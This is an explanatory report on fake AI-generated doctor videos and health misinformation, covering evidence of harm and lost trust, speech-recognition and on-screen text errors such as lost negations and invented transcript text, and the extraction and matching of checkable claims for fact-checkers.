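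Financial losses should be the easiest harm to document because purchases leave a record, but complaints will miss many of them. People rarely report a disappointing €13 e-book, and buyers who happened to get better have no reason to complain. Company revenue, such as Kilo's, overstates the losses because it includes sales that had nothing to do with fake doctors. The true loss must lie in the very wide range between the two.

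Doctors can describe the harm to themselves more precisely. Some have spent hours trying to get fakes removed, Malkoç writes, while defending their reputations.

Reports of harm to patients are harder to assess. Malkoç says that patients have abandoned prescribed treatment after watching deepfake doctors recommend alternatives, and cites Full Fact's investigation and an article in STAT News by the head of the American Medical Association. Both are press articles, not clinical case reports. To link an injury to a video, a doctor would need to know what the patient watched, when they stopped treatment and how the illness then developed. A patient admitted to hospital with very high blood sugar may not mention watching TikTok videos, and the doctor may not ask about them.

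*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes many studies of how easily AI produces false health content, but little direct evidence that such content has led to delayed treatment, misuse of medicines, hospital admissions or deaths. The review adds that such research may exist outside the literature it examined.

Injuries would also go undocumented if serious harm were rare but widely spread. Suppose a million people watch a video and one in 10,000 (an invented rate) stops taking a medicine because of it. Those 100 patients would probably have 100 different doctors, none of whom would see a pattern. An experiment with 300 people would almost certainly miss the effect too. The small average effect in Lee and Hameleers' experiment is therefore reassuring about the typical viewer, but much less so about someone who is seriously ill and looking for an alternative to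 treatment.

### Do fake doctors damage trust in real ones?

Malkoç argues that fake doctors may eventually do their greatest damage to people who don't believe them. Someone who has seen several fakes may start to doubt genuine advice from a hospital or public health agency. Dishonest people can also exploit this doubt by dismissing real recordings as fake, which the legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend".

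Malkoç's main figure comes from a survey of 5,041 US adults. Those who said they saw a lot of health misinformation on social media were more likely to have low trust in the health care system, with an odds ratio of 1.66 (95% interval 1.11–2.48). Malkoç describes this as "1.66 times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. For example, if 20% of the other respondents had low trust, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.66 gives odds of 0.415, or a probability of about 29%, so this group would be about one and a half times as likely to have low trust.

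The survey covered misinformation in general, so its results can't isolate the effect of fake doctors. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because people who already distrust doctors may look for alternative advice and find more misinformation. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as misinformation, so someone who believes vaccines are dangerous might well have been thinking of posts from health authorities.

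Experiments offer some support for the worry, mainly as it applies to trust in media. Vaccari and Chadwick found that a political deepfake left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning made people less convinced by a genuine recording. But distrusting an unknown doctor on TikTok is often sensible, and it needn't affect how patients feel about a doctor they have known for years.

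Malkoç proposes following people over time to see whether those who encounter more deepfakes lose trust in clinicians and become less likely to seek care, especially if their trust was low to begin with. Repeated surveys would show which change came first, but people choose much of what they watch, so something else could still explain both changes. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some people to watch videos of several fake doctors, then ask all participants weeks later how much they trust their own doctors.

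## Turning speech into text, and the errors that matter

To check a spoken claim, a fact-checker usually starts with a transcript. Software can make one in seconds and gets most of the words right, but a single wrong word can reverse medical advice. A person or LLM with only the transcript can't check the wording against the audio.

### From sound track to transcript

The software first uses a small model called a voice activity detector to find the parts of the soundtrack that contain speech. Background music makes this harder, and *Audio-visual Event Localization on Portrait Mode Short Videos* (2025) found it in a large proportion of clips from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Software can try to separate the voice from the music, but researchers sometimes skip this step. For example, *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (2026), a study of mental health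 on TikTok, transcribed the audio without separating them. The software can also mistake lyrics for a presenter's words, so the television captioning system in *CAST* (2026) checks separately for singing and rap.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the sound into words. It looks for the text that is most probable given the recording:

**transcript = the text *y* with the highest P(*y* | sound)**

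*MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's recogniser for medical dictation turns speech into text. The software measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A neural network then compares each moment with the sounds around it and, 25 times a second, gives a probability for each of 512 word pieces. The software combines these probabilities into the most likely text, and can use statistics about which pieces usually follow one another.

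Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI, has two parts. One processes up to 30 seconds of sound, and the other generates the text piece by piece, using both the sound and the text so far. This helps it produce fluent sentences even when the sound is unclear.

The transcript also needs punctuation, timestamps and, ideally, speaker labels. A missing comma can reverse a claim, turning "No, insulin is safe" into "No insulin is safe". Whisper adds punctuation itself, but labelling speakers usually takes a separate program.

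### Reading text on the screen

A speech recogniser would miss "11.2 → 5.4 in 14 days" in the invented turmeric video because those numbers appear only on the screen. Many short videos have no speech, just text over music. Optical character recognition (OCR) software takes still frames from the video, finds and reads any text in them, then merges the duplicates, since the same words stay on screen for many frames.

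Text in video is harder to read than text on a scanned page because it can move, vanish within a second or appear on an object, such as a pill bottle. In *Do Current Video LLMs Have Strong OCR Abilities?*, Fei, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind of reading, with 1,028 videos and 2,961 questions about what the text says, where it is, how it moves and when it appears.

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes two ways that prescription-reading software can fail. It can miss a drug's name entirely, so the drug is lost, or it can misread the name as another plausible word, which may go unnoticed. On-screen text can still help correct a transcript, because a creator may spell out a drug name that the speech recogniser misheard. But many creators also generate their subtitles with speech recognition, so the subtitles and the transcript may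 contain the same mistake.

### Word error rate

Researchers measure a recogniser's accuracy by comparing its transcript with a correct one made or checked by a person:

**word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken × 100**

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Because extra words count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%. The sentence in this invented example has 20 words.

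| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even if the new diet makes you feel well, do not stop your insulin until you have seen your doctor." | 0 | 0% | Correct |
| "Even if new diet makes you feel well, do not stop your insulin until you have seen your doctor." | 1 | 5% | Unchanged |
| "Even if the new diet makes you feel well, do stop your insulin until you have seen your doctor." | 1 | 5% | Reversed |
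| "Even if new diet make you feel well, do not stop your insulin till you have seen your doctor." | 3 | 15% | Unchanged |

Omitting "the" and omitting "not" each produce a 5% word error rate, but someone with type 1 diabetes could die from following the transcript that lacks "not". The last transcript has three times that error rate and is safe to follow.

In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech with what the patients had said. They rated how much each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their ratings poorly, and so did newer measures that compare the meaning of two texts.

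Medical words are also too rare to affect the overall score much. They make up 2.7% of the words in a set of mock consultations that Behling (2026) analysed in *MedWER*. A recogniser that got every medical term wrong but made no other mistakes could still have a word error rate of only 2.7%.

### Drug names, numbers and negation

A checker needs to know how often a recogniser makes each kind of dangerous mistake. Drug names are difficult because they are rare in ordinary speech and often sound alike. Behling counts a multi-word name as a single unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" scores as completely wrong, not half right. The difference matters because lispro acts within minutes, while glargine lasts about a day. An error in part of a word can also change the meaning, as in Wu and colleagues' example of "hypo-" (too low) and "hyper-" (too high).

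Transcripts can give the wrong figure or unit for doses and other quantities. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and transcribed them with Whisper. One patient's pain was transcribed as lasting two days instead of two hours. Another patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript had three or four steps. Writing "seven" for "7" may also count as an error, although it makes no difference to a fact-checker.

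Negation is easy to lose because "not" is short and speakers often contract it, as in "don't" or "isn't". Even without added noise, 19% of the transcripts in Jiang's test had at least one medical finding wrongly affirmed or denied. The consultations averaged more than 11 minutes, so the share should be lower for one-minute videos.

Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, from 13.6%, when an LLM wrote medical notes from the transcripts. Another LLM judged which notes were unsafe, so the exact figures depend on both models and the speech recogniser.

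### How accurate current systems are

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven systems in October and November 2026 for *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), the best recent comparison. They work for a company that makes dictation software, and most of their English recordings are of one person reading aloud. Wu and colleagues tested fewer systems, on doctors' dictation in four specialties.

| Speech | System | Word error rate |
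|---|---|---|
| English read in a quiet room (Mansoor and colleagues) | Eleven systems at default settings | 6.9–13.6% |
| Hindi (Mansoor and colleagues) | The same systems | 2.6–34.6% |
| Emirati Arabic (Mansoor and colleagues) | The same systems | 48.8–61.8% |
| English medical dictation (Wu and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3 | 25.3–44.5% |
| English medical dictation (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0–21.3% |
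| English medical dictation (Wu and colleagues) | MedASR | 4.6–8.7% |

MedASR had an advantage because Google trained it on other recordings from the same collection. A recogniser trained on dictation can also do badly on conversation. In Behling's test, MedASR got 42.8% of the words wrong in mock consultations, about twice the error rate of small general-purpose recognisers. Health videos are usually closer to conversation than to dictation, so a medical recogniser may be a poor choice for them.

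Accents make medical terms even harder to transcribe. Behling found that a small version of Whisper had an error rate of 23.0% for all words and 30.8% for medical terms on accented English with Indian drug names. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) reports that systems with error rates below 5% on standard English do five to ten times worse with African accents. In some African languages, the error rate exceeds 100%.

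Most systems in Mansoor's test had error rates below 10% in the European languages and Mandarin. But medical speech is harder to transcribe than ordinary speech, especially where training recordings are scarce. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) trained versions of Whisper on medical recordings and reduced the error rate to 7.7% in English but only to 45.0% in German, for which it had just 86 training clips.

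Some of these errors are only differences in spelling. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a correct transcript can be scored as containing errors. In *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026), a study of clinical speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 28.3% to 15.8% when the researchers accepted medical terms written in either of two scripts.

Mixing languages causes more serious losses. Vietnamese doctors, for example, often use English drug names in Vietnamese sentences, according to *ViMedCSS* (2026). Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language and set each speech-to-text system to expect only English. Gemini, Deepgram and a version of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings. Whisper sometimes translated the other language into English, which left no visible gap in the transcript. People switch languages more smoothly than these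 joined clips do, so the exact rates may not apply to videos.

### Words that nobody said

Recognisers can also invent text. The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). It tested Whisper on 13,140 short interview recordings, many with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and looked for passages that changed. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened butter the first time and one about egg wash the second.

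The study found invented text in Whisper's transcripts of 1.4% of the recordings. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included something potentially harmful, such as violence, a false health condition or a made-up website. Invented text was more common in transcripts of recordings with longer pauses. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 affected recordings still resulted in invented text.

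Services from five other companies invented no text in transcribing the same 187 recordings. But the researchers had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result doesn't show that the other services never invent text.

Whisper's invented text comes from its decoder, the half of the model that writes the transcript. When the decoder has little speech to guide it, it continues with whatever text is likely, as Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips and 97% of 600 music clips. Videos that set on-screen text to music are therefore close to the worst case for Whisper.

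Most of these inventions are easy to recognise. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), the same model wrote text for nearly every recording of city noise, but for more than half it wrote only "so". Another common invention is "Thank you for watching". A plausible medical sentence is more dangerous. When Jiang and colleagues added background voices to a consultation about a sore ankle, the words "I take Metformin" appeared in the transcript. In a video by a real doctor, an error like that could lead a fact-checker to accuse the doctor of saying something they never said.

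Newer speech recognisers vary in how often they produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three recent ones, including Qwen3-ASR, did so for 25–29% of noise recordings. In Mansoor's test of ten clips without speech, OpenAI's older Whisper service produced text for all ten and its newer streaming service for none, but ten clips are too few to show that the problem is solved.

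It is easy to make a recogniser invent fewer words, but it may then miss real speech. One version of Whisper, trained on Malay and on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on recordings without speech and on clips of a synthetic voice speaking the commonly invented phrases. The retrained model invented words for only one silent clip in 42, and its recovery of spoken phrases rose to 83%, but it still wrote words for almost half of the real-world recordings without voices.

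Removing silence before recognition can similarly reduce accuracy. When Mansoor and colleagues did this with a popular voice detector, Whisper's error rate on whispered English rose from 10% to 51%, because the detector classified much of the whispering as silence. A different detector barely changed the rate.

### What automatic captions leave out

Automatic captions record what was said and when, so a fact-checker can search a long video for "insulin" and jump to the right moment. They usually leave out how the speaker said it. If a doctor says "Sure, throw away your insulin, what could go wrong?", viewers hear the sarcasm, but the caption can look like advice.

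Captions often omit changes of speaker too, which matters when doctors correct misinformation. Suppose a doctor plays a clip of someone else saying "Turmeric can replace your metformin", then shakes her head while a red cross appears on the screen. The transcript contains only the false claim, so anyone relying on it would count her as a source of misinformation. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) found that when people talk over each other, a recogniser may capture only one of them.

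Some services also tidy up speech without marking the changes. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the six services tested in 2023 removed words such as "um", and some removed repeated words. This makes captions easier to read but can hide a speaker's hesitation. Marking doubtful words would be more useful, and *CAST* does this by asking for "[?]" where speech is unintelligible.

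### How to catch the dangerous errors

One way to find transcription errors is to run two speech recognisers and look for disagreements. If each gets 100 of 1,000 drug names wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 10 names. The other 180 or so mistakes would show up as disagreements.

Different speech recognisers make related mistakes. A mumbled word is hard for any system, and Zolkepli notes that developers trained several rival recognisers on transcripts made by Whisper. Of the 220 non-English clips in Mansoor's test, 21 had error rates above 30% on all eleven systems, and 20 of those were in Arabic dialects. Comparing recognisers will therefore work best when they have different designs and handle the language well.

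Software can also correct the transcript afterwards. In *MedAstra* (2026), a test of easily confused medical terms, ordinary transcripts had 71.6% of the terms right. Correction with a medical database raised this to 82.4%, but a system that worked directly from the audio reached 89.6%. Correction can introduce convincing errors. One clean-up method in *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a study of Korean-English medical lectures, confused two classes of cancer drug.

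The safest check is to listen again to the parts where a mistake could hurt someone. Checkers can use the transcript's timestamps to replay a few seconds around each drug name, dose and instruction to start or stop a treatment. Searching the transcript for "not" isn't enough, because the most dangerous errors are the places where the word was left out, and a search won't find those.

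## From transcript to checkable claims

Even an accurate transcript can be hard to check, because a ten-minute health video mixes greetings, jokes, opinions and sales talk with a few statements that a doctor could compare with research. Claim extraction means finding those statements and rewriting each one so that someone who hasn't seen the video can understand it. If the rewritten claim differs from what the speaker meant, even a careful fact-checker will judge the wrong claim.

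This invented script takes about ten seconds to say:

"I've treated thousands of patients. Half a teaspoon of turmeric works as well as metformin. My sister came off her tablets in three weeks."

It contains three spoken claims and one that the speaker leaves viewers to work out.

| Part of the message | Checkable claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The person in the video is a clinician who has treated thousands of patients | Medical register, employer |
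| The comparison | Half a teaspoon of turmeric lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes as much as metformin does | Medical research |
| The anecdote | The speaker's sister took turmeric and stopped her diabetes tablets within three weeks | The sister and her medical records |
| The unstated advice | People with type 2 diabetes can safely stop metformin if they take turmeric | Medical research and treatment guidelines |

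Each claim needs to be judged separately. A real doctor with thousands of patients can be wrong about turmeric (a later section compares it with metformin), and the sister may have stopped her tablets for another reason, such as losing weight. The unstated advice could do the most harm and is the easiest to miss.

### Six steps from speech to claim

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
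| Divide the transcript | The full text with timestamps | Three sentences, each with a start and end time | Cutting a claim in half |
| Pick passages worth checking | Three sentences | The ones that matter | Dropping the speaker's credentials |
| Resolve "it", "this" and "her" | "Her tablets" | "The speaker's sister's [diabetes] tablets" | Guessing the wrong drug |
| Split compound sentences | "She came off her tablets in three weeks" | She stopped her tablets; it took three weeks | Losing the link with turmeric |
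| Rewrite each claim to stand alone | "Works as well as metformin" | The full comparison in the table above | Leaving out the dose or the disease |
| Match it to earlier fact-checks | The finished claim | Fact-checks of the same claim | Finding one about cinnamon |

Software usually divides a transcript at full stops or pauses. Whisper produces segments of up to 30 seconds, so a claim can start in one segment and finish in the next. Even a complete sentence can be unclear without context. In a video about turmeric, a speaker might say "My sister came off her tablets in three weeks", but a model given only that sentence can't connect it to turmeric. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research extraction tool that gives an LLM the neighbouring sentences as context.

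Choosing passages means deciding whether evidence could settle a statement and whether it is worth checking. Claimify handles only the first decision. It drops sentences with nothing to check and removes the uncheckable parts of others, so "Amazingly, half a teaspoon of turmeric works as well as metformin" would lose its first word. To set priorities, *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese medical fact-checking project, uses an LLM to assess how widely a claim circulates, whether the public wants an answer, how the answer might change people's decisions and how topical the claim is.

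*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) advises against training software on fact-checkers' past choices of which claims to check. Fact-checkers don't have time for many claims that deserve checking, so the software would learn to treat similar claims as unimportant.

A filter that looks only for health claims can miss statements that make a speaker seem credible. In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) had small language models search video transcripts for statements about illness, its causes, treatment and prevention, and well-being. "I've treated thousands of patients" doesn't clearly fit that definition, but it gives viewers a reason to believe what the speaker says next.

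An extractor needs the previous sentence, which mentions metformin, to resolve "her tablets". The sister might take a different diabetes drug, so "diabetes tablets" is safer than "metformin". Claimify puts such additions in square brackets to show that the speaker didn't say them. It also looks for ambiguous grammar. "Turmeric and cinnamon lower blood sugar and cholesterol", for example, could mean that each spice does both or that each does one.

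Claimify interprets an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This prevents false accusations, but sellers who make vaguer claims get less scrutiny.

Splitting makes claims easier to check, but it has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that someone could keep splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York until one of the claims was "California exists". Splitting the turmeric comparison into "turmeric works" and "metformin works" would lose the comparison. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a system for YouTube videos that has this problem. In its example, a speaker says men are superior to women because they are physically and mentally stronger, and the system turns this into two questions about strength and drops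 the claim of superiority. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the LLM identify how the parts of a sentence relate before it splits them.

The finished claim has to make sense alone, but people disagree about how much context is enough. Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether the missing context would change the verdict:

1. Write the claim again with as much context as possible. "Turmeric works as well as metformin" becomes "Half a teaspoon of turmeric works as well as metformin [at lowering blood sugar in type 2 diabetes]".
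2. Search for evidence on each version separately.
3. Compare the verdicts. If they differ, the short version left out something important.

A search for a shortened version of the claim might find a study of a concentrated extract, which wouldn't show whether half a teaspoon of kitchen spice works.

LLMs are good at this kind of rewriting when the source is tidy. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 AI-written answers. Only one claim misrepresented its source, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. Speech should be harder, because speakers interrupt each other, trail off and point at things instead of naming them.

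People keep repeating false claims in new words, so matching a new sentence to a claim already checked can save fact checkers from repeating their work. Full Fact's software turns each claim and each new sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for vectors that point in similar directions. *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), by the charity's AI team, reports that this method often confused different people or places, so the team added software that recognises names and trained another model to judge whether two claims match.

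It is easy to make similar mistakes with the drugs and spices in health claims. Health claims also differ in strength. Science Feedback has examined the claim that turmeric lowers high blood sugar, which is close to the claim in the script but weaker. Turmeric could lower blood sugar slightly and still be a dangerous substitute for metformin.

### Hedges, questions and "doctors won't tell you"

A speaker may hedge a claim, as in "Turmeric may work as well as metformin", which is almost impossible to disprove because of the word "may". Removing the hedge during extraction makes the speaker sound more certain than they were, but keeping it leaves a claim that is hardly worth checking. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, uses an extraction prompt that instructs the model to keep a vague claim equally vague or leave it out. For health videos, it would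 help to keep the hedge and record what the speaker does next, because a hedge followed by "Link in bio" probably does little to discourage viewers.

Claims in questions are easy to miss because a question can assume a claim without being true or false itself. "Why do doctors still prescribe metformin when turmeric works just as well?" falsely assumes that the two work equally well. *AFaCTA* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, missed an assumed claim in a post asking who should lead the response to "the growing #coronavirus threat". The model overlooked the factual claim that the threat was growing. Newer models should do better, but only if their instructions don't tell them to skip questions.

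"Doctors won't tell you this" is even harder to extract. Taken alone, the sentence is a complaint about doctors, and "this" might refer to the sentence before it or the one after. In the video, the speaker uses it to promise a secret and to explain in advance why viewers' own doctors will disagree. An extractor that works sentence by sentence will probably drop it as opinion. The extractor should instead record an allegation that doctors are hiding a treatment and attach it to the turmeric claim.

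Several sentences can also together imply a claim that none of them states. A post in the CheckThat! Lab's data lists decades of research that produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, then ends, "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" The implied claim is that the COVID-19 vaccine can't be trusted. A checker who looked up each research period would not have checked that claim.

### How much may an extractor write down that nobody said?

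On a strict view, an extractor should add nothing to what the speaker said. Metropolitansky and Larson require entailment, which means that if the source is true, the extracted claim must be true too. The turmeric script's unstated advice, that a patient can safely change treatment without a doctor, fails this test because it wouldn't follow even if turmeric lowered blood sugar as much as metformin. A strict extractor would therefore leave the advice out, which protects speakers from accusations based on a computer's guess.

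*Measuring Google AI Overviews* uses a stricter prompt, which excludes advice even when the text states it outright. Excluding advice is logical, because an instruction such as "Stop taking your tablets" isn't true or false, and it may suit a study of search results. In a health video, however, it would remove the sentence most likely to injure someone. Rewriting the instruction as "It is safe to stop these tablets" gives a checker a claim to test.

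*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues for going beyond strict logic to include the conclusions that people would typically draw. It defines misleading information as correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. The SIMODS fact-checkers followed a similar rule, counting falsehoods that a post clearly implied.

It is hard to decide which implied claims to extract. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on teaching AI models to recognise implications, defines an implied statement as one that a reader can infer from a passage that doesn't explicitly state it. A viewer could infer from the turmeric script that tablets are unnatural, that the speaker's family has diabetes, or that turmeric takes three weeks to work. If an extractor listed every such inference, the important claim would be hard to find.

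Claimify's test for ambiguous wording could help here too. If most viewers would agree that the video tells people they can stop taking their tablets, the extractor should record that claim and mark it as implied. It should keep the claim separate from the spoken ones and list the words and pictures that support it. A person can then reject a bad inference in a minute or two, but nobody will review one that the software never recorded. The published verdict must also describe the advice as implied by the video, not as given by the doctor.

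### Precision, recall and coverage

Two measures describe how well an extractor works:

**precision = correct claims extracted ÷ all claims extracted**

**recall = correct claims extracted ÷ all claims it should have extracted**

Suppose a tool finds the turmeric comparison and the anecdote but also returns "Turmeric cures cancer", which the speaker never suggested. Two of its three claims are correct, so its precision is 67%. It found two of the four claims in the script, so its recall is 50%. Researchers often combine the two measures:

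**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Here F1 is 57%. Low precision wastes a fact-checker's time, but low recall is worse for safety because nobody sees the missing claims.

Coverage is a finer measure of whether the claims capture all the checkable information in the source and leave out the rest. "Turmeric works as well as metformin" would count as a success if a researcher only checked whether the tool had found something in the sentence, even though it omits the half teaspoon. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore divide each sentence into small pieces of information and count how many the claims include.

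The test of Claimify used 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In the table, precision is the share of captured pieces that were checkable, and recall is the share of checkable pieces that the method captured.

| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 98.6% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
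| DnD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 92.2% |

VeriScore is very selective and misses almost half of the checkable information. DnD captures the most, but it also includes a lot of opinion, and about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the source. Claimify has the best balance. It was only slightly ahead on the test of missing context, with satisfactory results for about 80% of claims, compared with 78–79% for the others.

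GPT-4o both extracted the claims and did most of the grading, although the researchers checked samples by hand and usually agreed with it. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't test speech or social media posts. Later researchers have kept the basic approach. *TriQua* (2026) shows that current methods differ mainly in whether they split claims and add context in one step or two.

### The CheckThat! competition

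CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software. In 2025 one of its tasks was claim normalisation, which means rewriting a messy social media post as the short claim a fact-checker would investigate. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov had introduced the task in *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023). Claim normalisation resembles the last steps of claim extraction, except that each post has only one correct answer.

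*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes the organisers' dataset of 28,012 posts in 20 languages, each paired with a claim from a fact-checking organisation. Some posts repeat the same text three times. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (Almada, Mariano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Portuguese posts averaged about 75 words and the finished claims about 15.

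Eighteen teams entered, and the organisers scored their systems with METEOR, which compares the words in a system's answer with those in the fact-checker's version and counts synonyms and different word endings as matches. A perfect match scores close to 1. The best score was 0.457 in English, 0.608 in Spanish and 0.134 in Korean, for which the teams had no training examples.

These scores don't measure what share of the claims was right. If the fact-checker wrote "Turmeric works as well as metformin", the answer "Turmeric doesn't work as well as metformin" would score well because it contains nearly all the same words. "A kitchen spice can replace a standard diabetes drug" would score badly, although it is much closer in meaning.

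Some of the reference answers are also poor. For the post about the missing HIV and cancer vaccines, the official answer, as given by Sundriyal and colleagues, treats those vaccines as a reason to refuse the COVID-19 one, although the post's argument was that no such vaccines exist. Another post, reproduced in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, promotes drinking water at set times and includes the words "Helps to avoid heart attack". The normalised claim mentions only "different health benefits" and omits the heart attack claim, which most needs checking.

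The 2026 competition dropped normalisation. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes its tasks as finding the scientific paper that a post refers to, checking claims with numbers or dates, and writing a full fact-checking article. Numbers deserve special attention because they make a claim seem more credible. "Half a teaspoon" and "three weeks" do this in the turmeric script, which is another reason to keep them in the rewritten claim.

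### Tests on health videos

Farid and colleagues tested small models that can run offline on transcripts of 286 mental health videos from YouTube and BitChute. On the English transcripts, the best model, Qwen3-8B, was right about 86.6% of the claims it returned (precision) and found 41.3% of the claims it should have (recall). On a Bangla translation, Phi-4 reached 80.9% precision and 52.7% recall. The models had to extract claims and then pick out the misinformation, so the scores may reflect mistakes in both steps. The team did not train the models for the task, so these results probably underestimate what such models can do.

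In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether isolating a claim makes it easier to judge. They collected 336 TikTok videos about pregnancy and had an LLM write separate transcripts of the speech, the visuals and the on-screen text. Clinicians then marked 409 health statements. About 30% of the statements and about 41% of the videos were inaccurate. The share was higher for videos because a single inaccurate statement can make a whole video inaccurate.

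LLMs did about 15% worse at finding inaccuracies in a whole video transcript than at judging a single statement. This supports extracting claims before checking them, but clinicians had chosen the statements by hand. Software would miss some of them, which would reduce the advantage.

### Finding the false passage in a long video

Most software for detecting video misinformation gives one verdict on the whole video, which is little help with a 55-minute broadcast. Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*, trained models to find the passages that contain false claims. Their data come from Brazilian politics, but many of the false claims are from the COVID-19 pandemic.

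The researchers started with 6,685 false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, that the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos had collected. They downloaded 525 source videos, transcribed them with Whisper and added 121 transcripts from the agency. To locate each claim, they converted the claim and every transcript segment into vectors and picked the most similar segment. They discarded pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or less, because the texts usually meant different things. That left 2,996 pairs to check by hand, along with the segments just before and after each match.

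Two annotators checked 2,373 matches and removed the 18 on which they disagreed, leaving a dataset of 2,355 false passages from 538 videos and transcripts. A second dataset has 78 false claims about electoral fraud from 77 videos by voters. Together, the two datasets have 2,433 annotated passages.

The team treated the nearly 337,000 remaining segments from the Bolsonaro videos as free of misinformation. Some surely contain it, because Bolsonaro repeated many of his false claims, but the agency linked each claim to only one source and the matching method looked for only one passage per claim. A model that correctly spotted a repeat would therefore be marked wrong.

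Matos and colleagues trained two Portuguese language models, BERTimbau and PTT5. Because only 0.7% of the data was false passages, they also tried training on fewer ordinary segments, using between 1 and 100 for each false passage. The table shows each model's results with equal numbers of false and ordinary segments, with its best mix, and with all the data.

| Model | Ordinary segments per false passage in training | Macro F1 | Precision for false passages | Recall for false passages (recalculated) |
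|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau | 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| BERTimbau | 75 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| BERTimbau | All | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| PTT5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| PTT5 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| PTT5 | All | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for false passages and ordinary ones. Nearly all passages are ordinary, so a model that flagged nothing would score about 0.5. The top result of 0.68 is only about 0.18 higher than that.

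The recall column needs an explanation. The paper gives the best model a recall of 0.99 for false passages, but that doesn't fit its other results. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for false passages and the recall for ordinary ones, was 0.69. If the model had caught 99% of the false passages, it would have wrongly flagged about 60% of the ordinary ones, and its precision would have been around 1% instead of 43%. The numbers fit if 0.99 is the recall for ordinary passages. The recall for false ones is then:

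**2 × 0.69 − 0.99 = 0.39**

The best model found about four in ten false passages, and a little under half of the passages it flagged were false. In a broadcast with 16 false claims, like one that Matos and colleagues use as an example, it would find about six and wrongly flag about eight other passages. A fact-checker could review those 14 passages in perhaps ten minutes instead of watching for an hour, but would miss the other ten false claims.

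In a further test, the researchers replaced the false passages with the agency's edited versions, which add context in brackets, such as who "he" is. Macro F1 rose to 0.81. The researchers attribute the improvement to removing noise from the transcripts, and clearer wording probably helped. But the ordinary segments were still raw speech, so the models may partly have learned to distinguish journalists' writing from politicians' speech.

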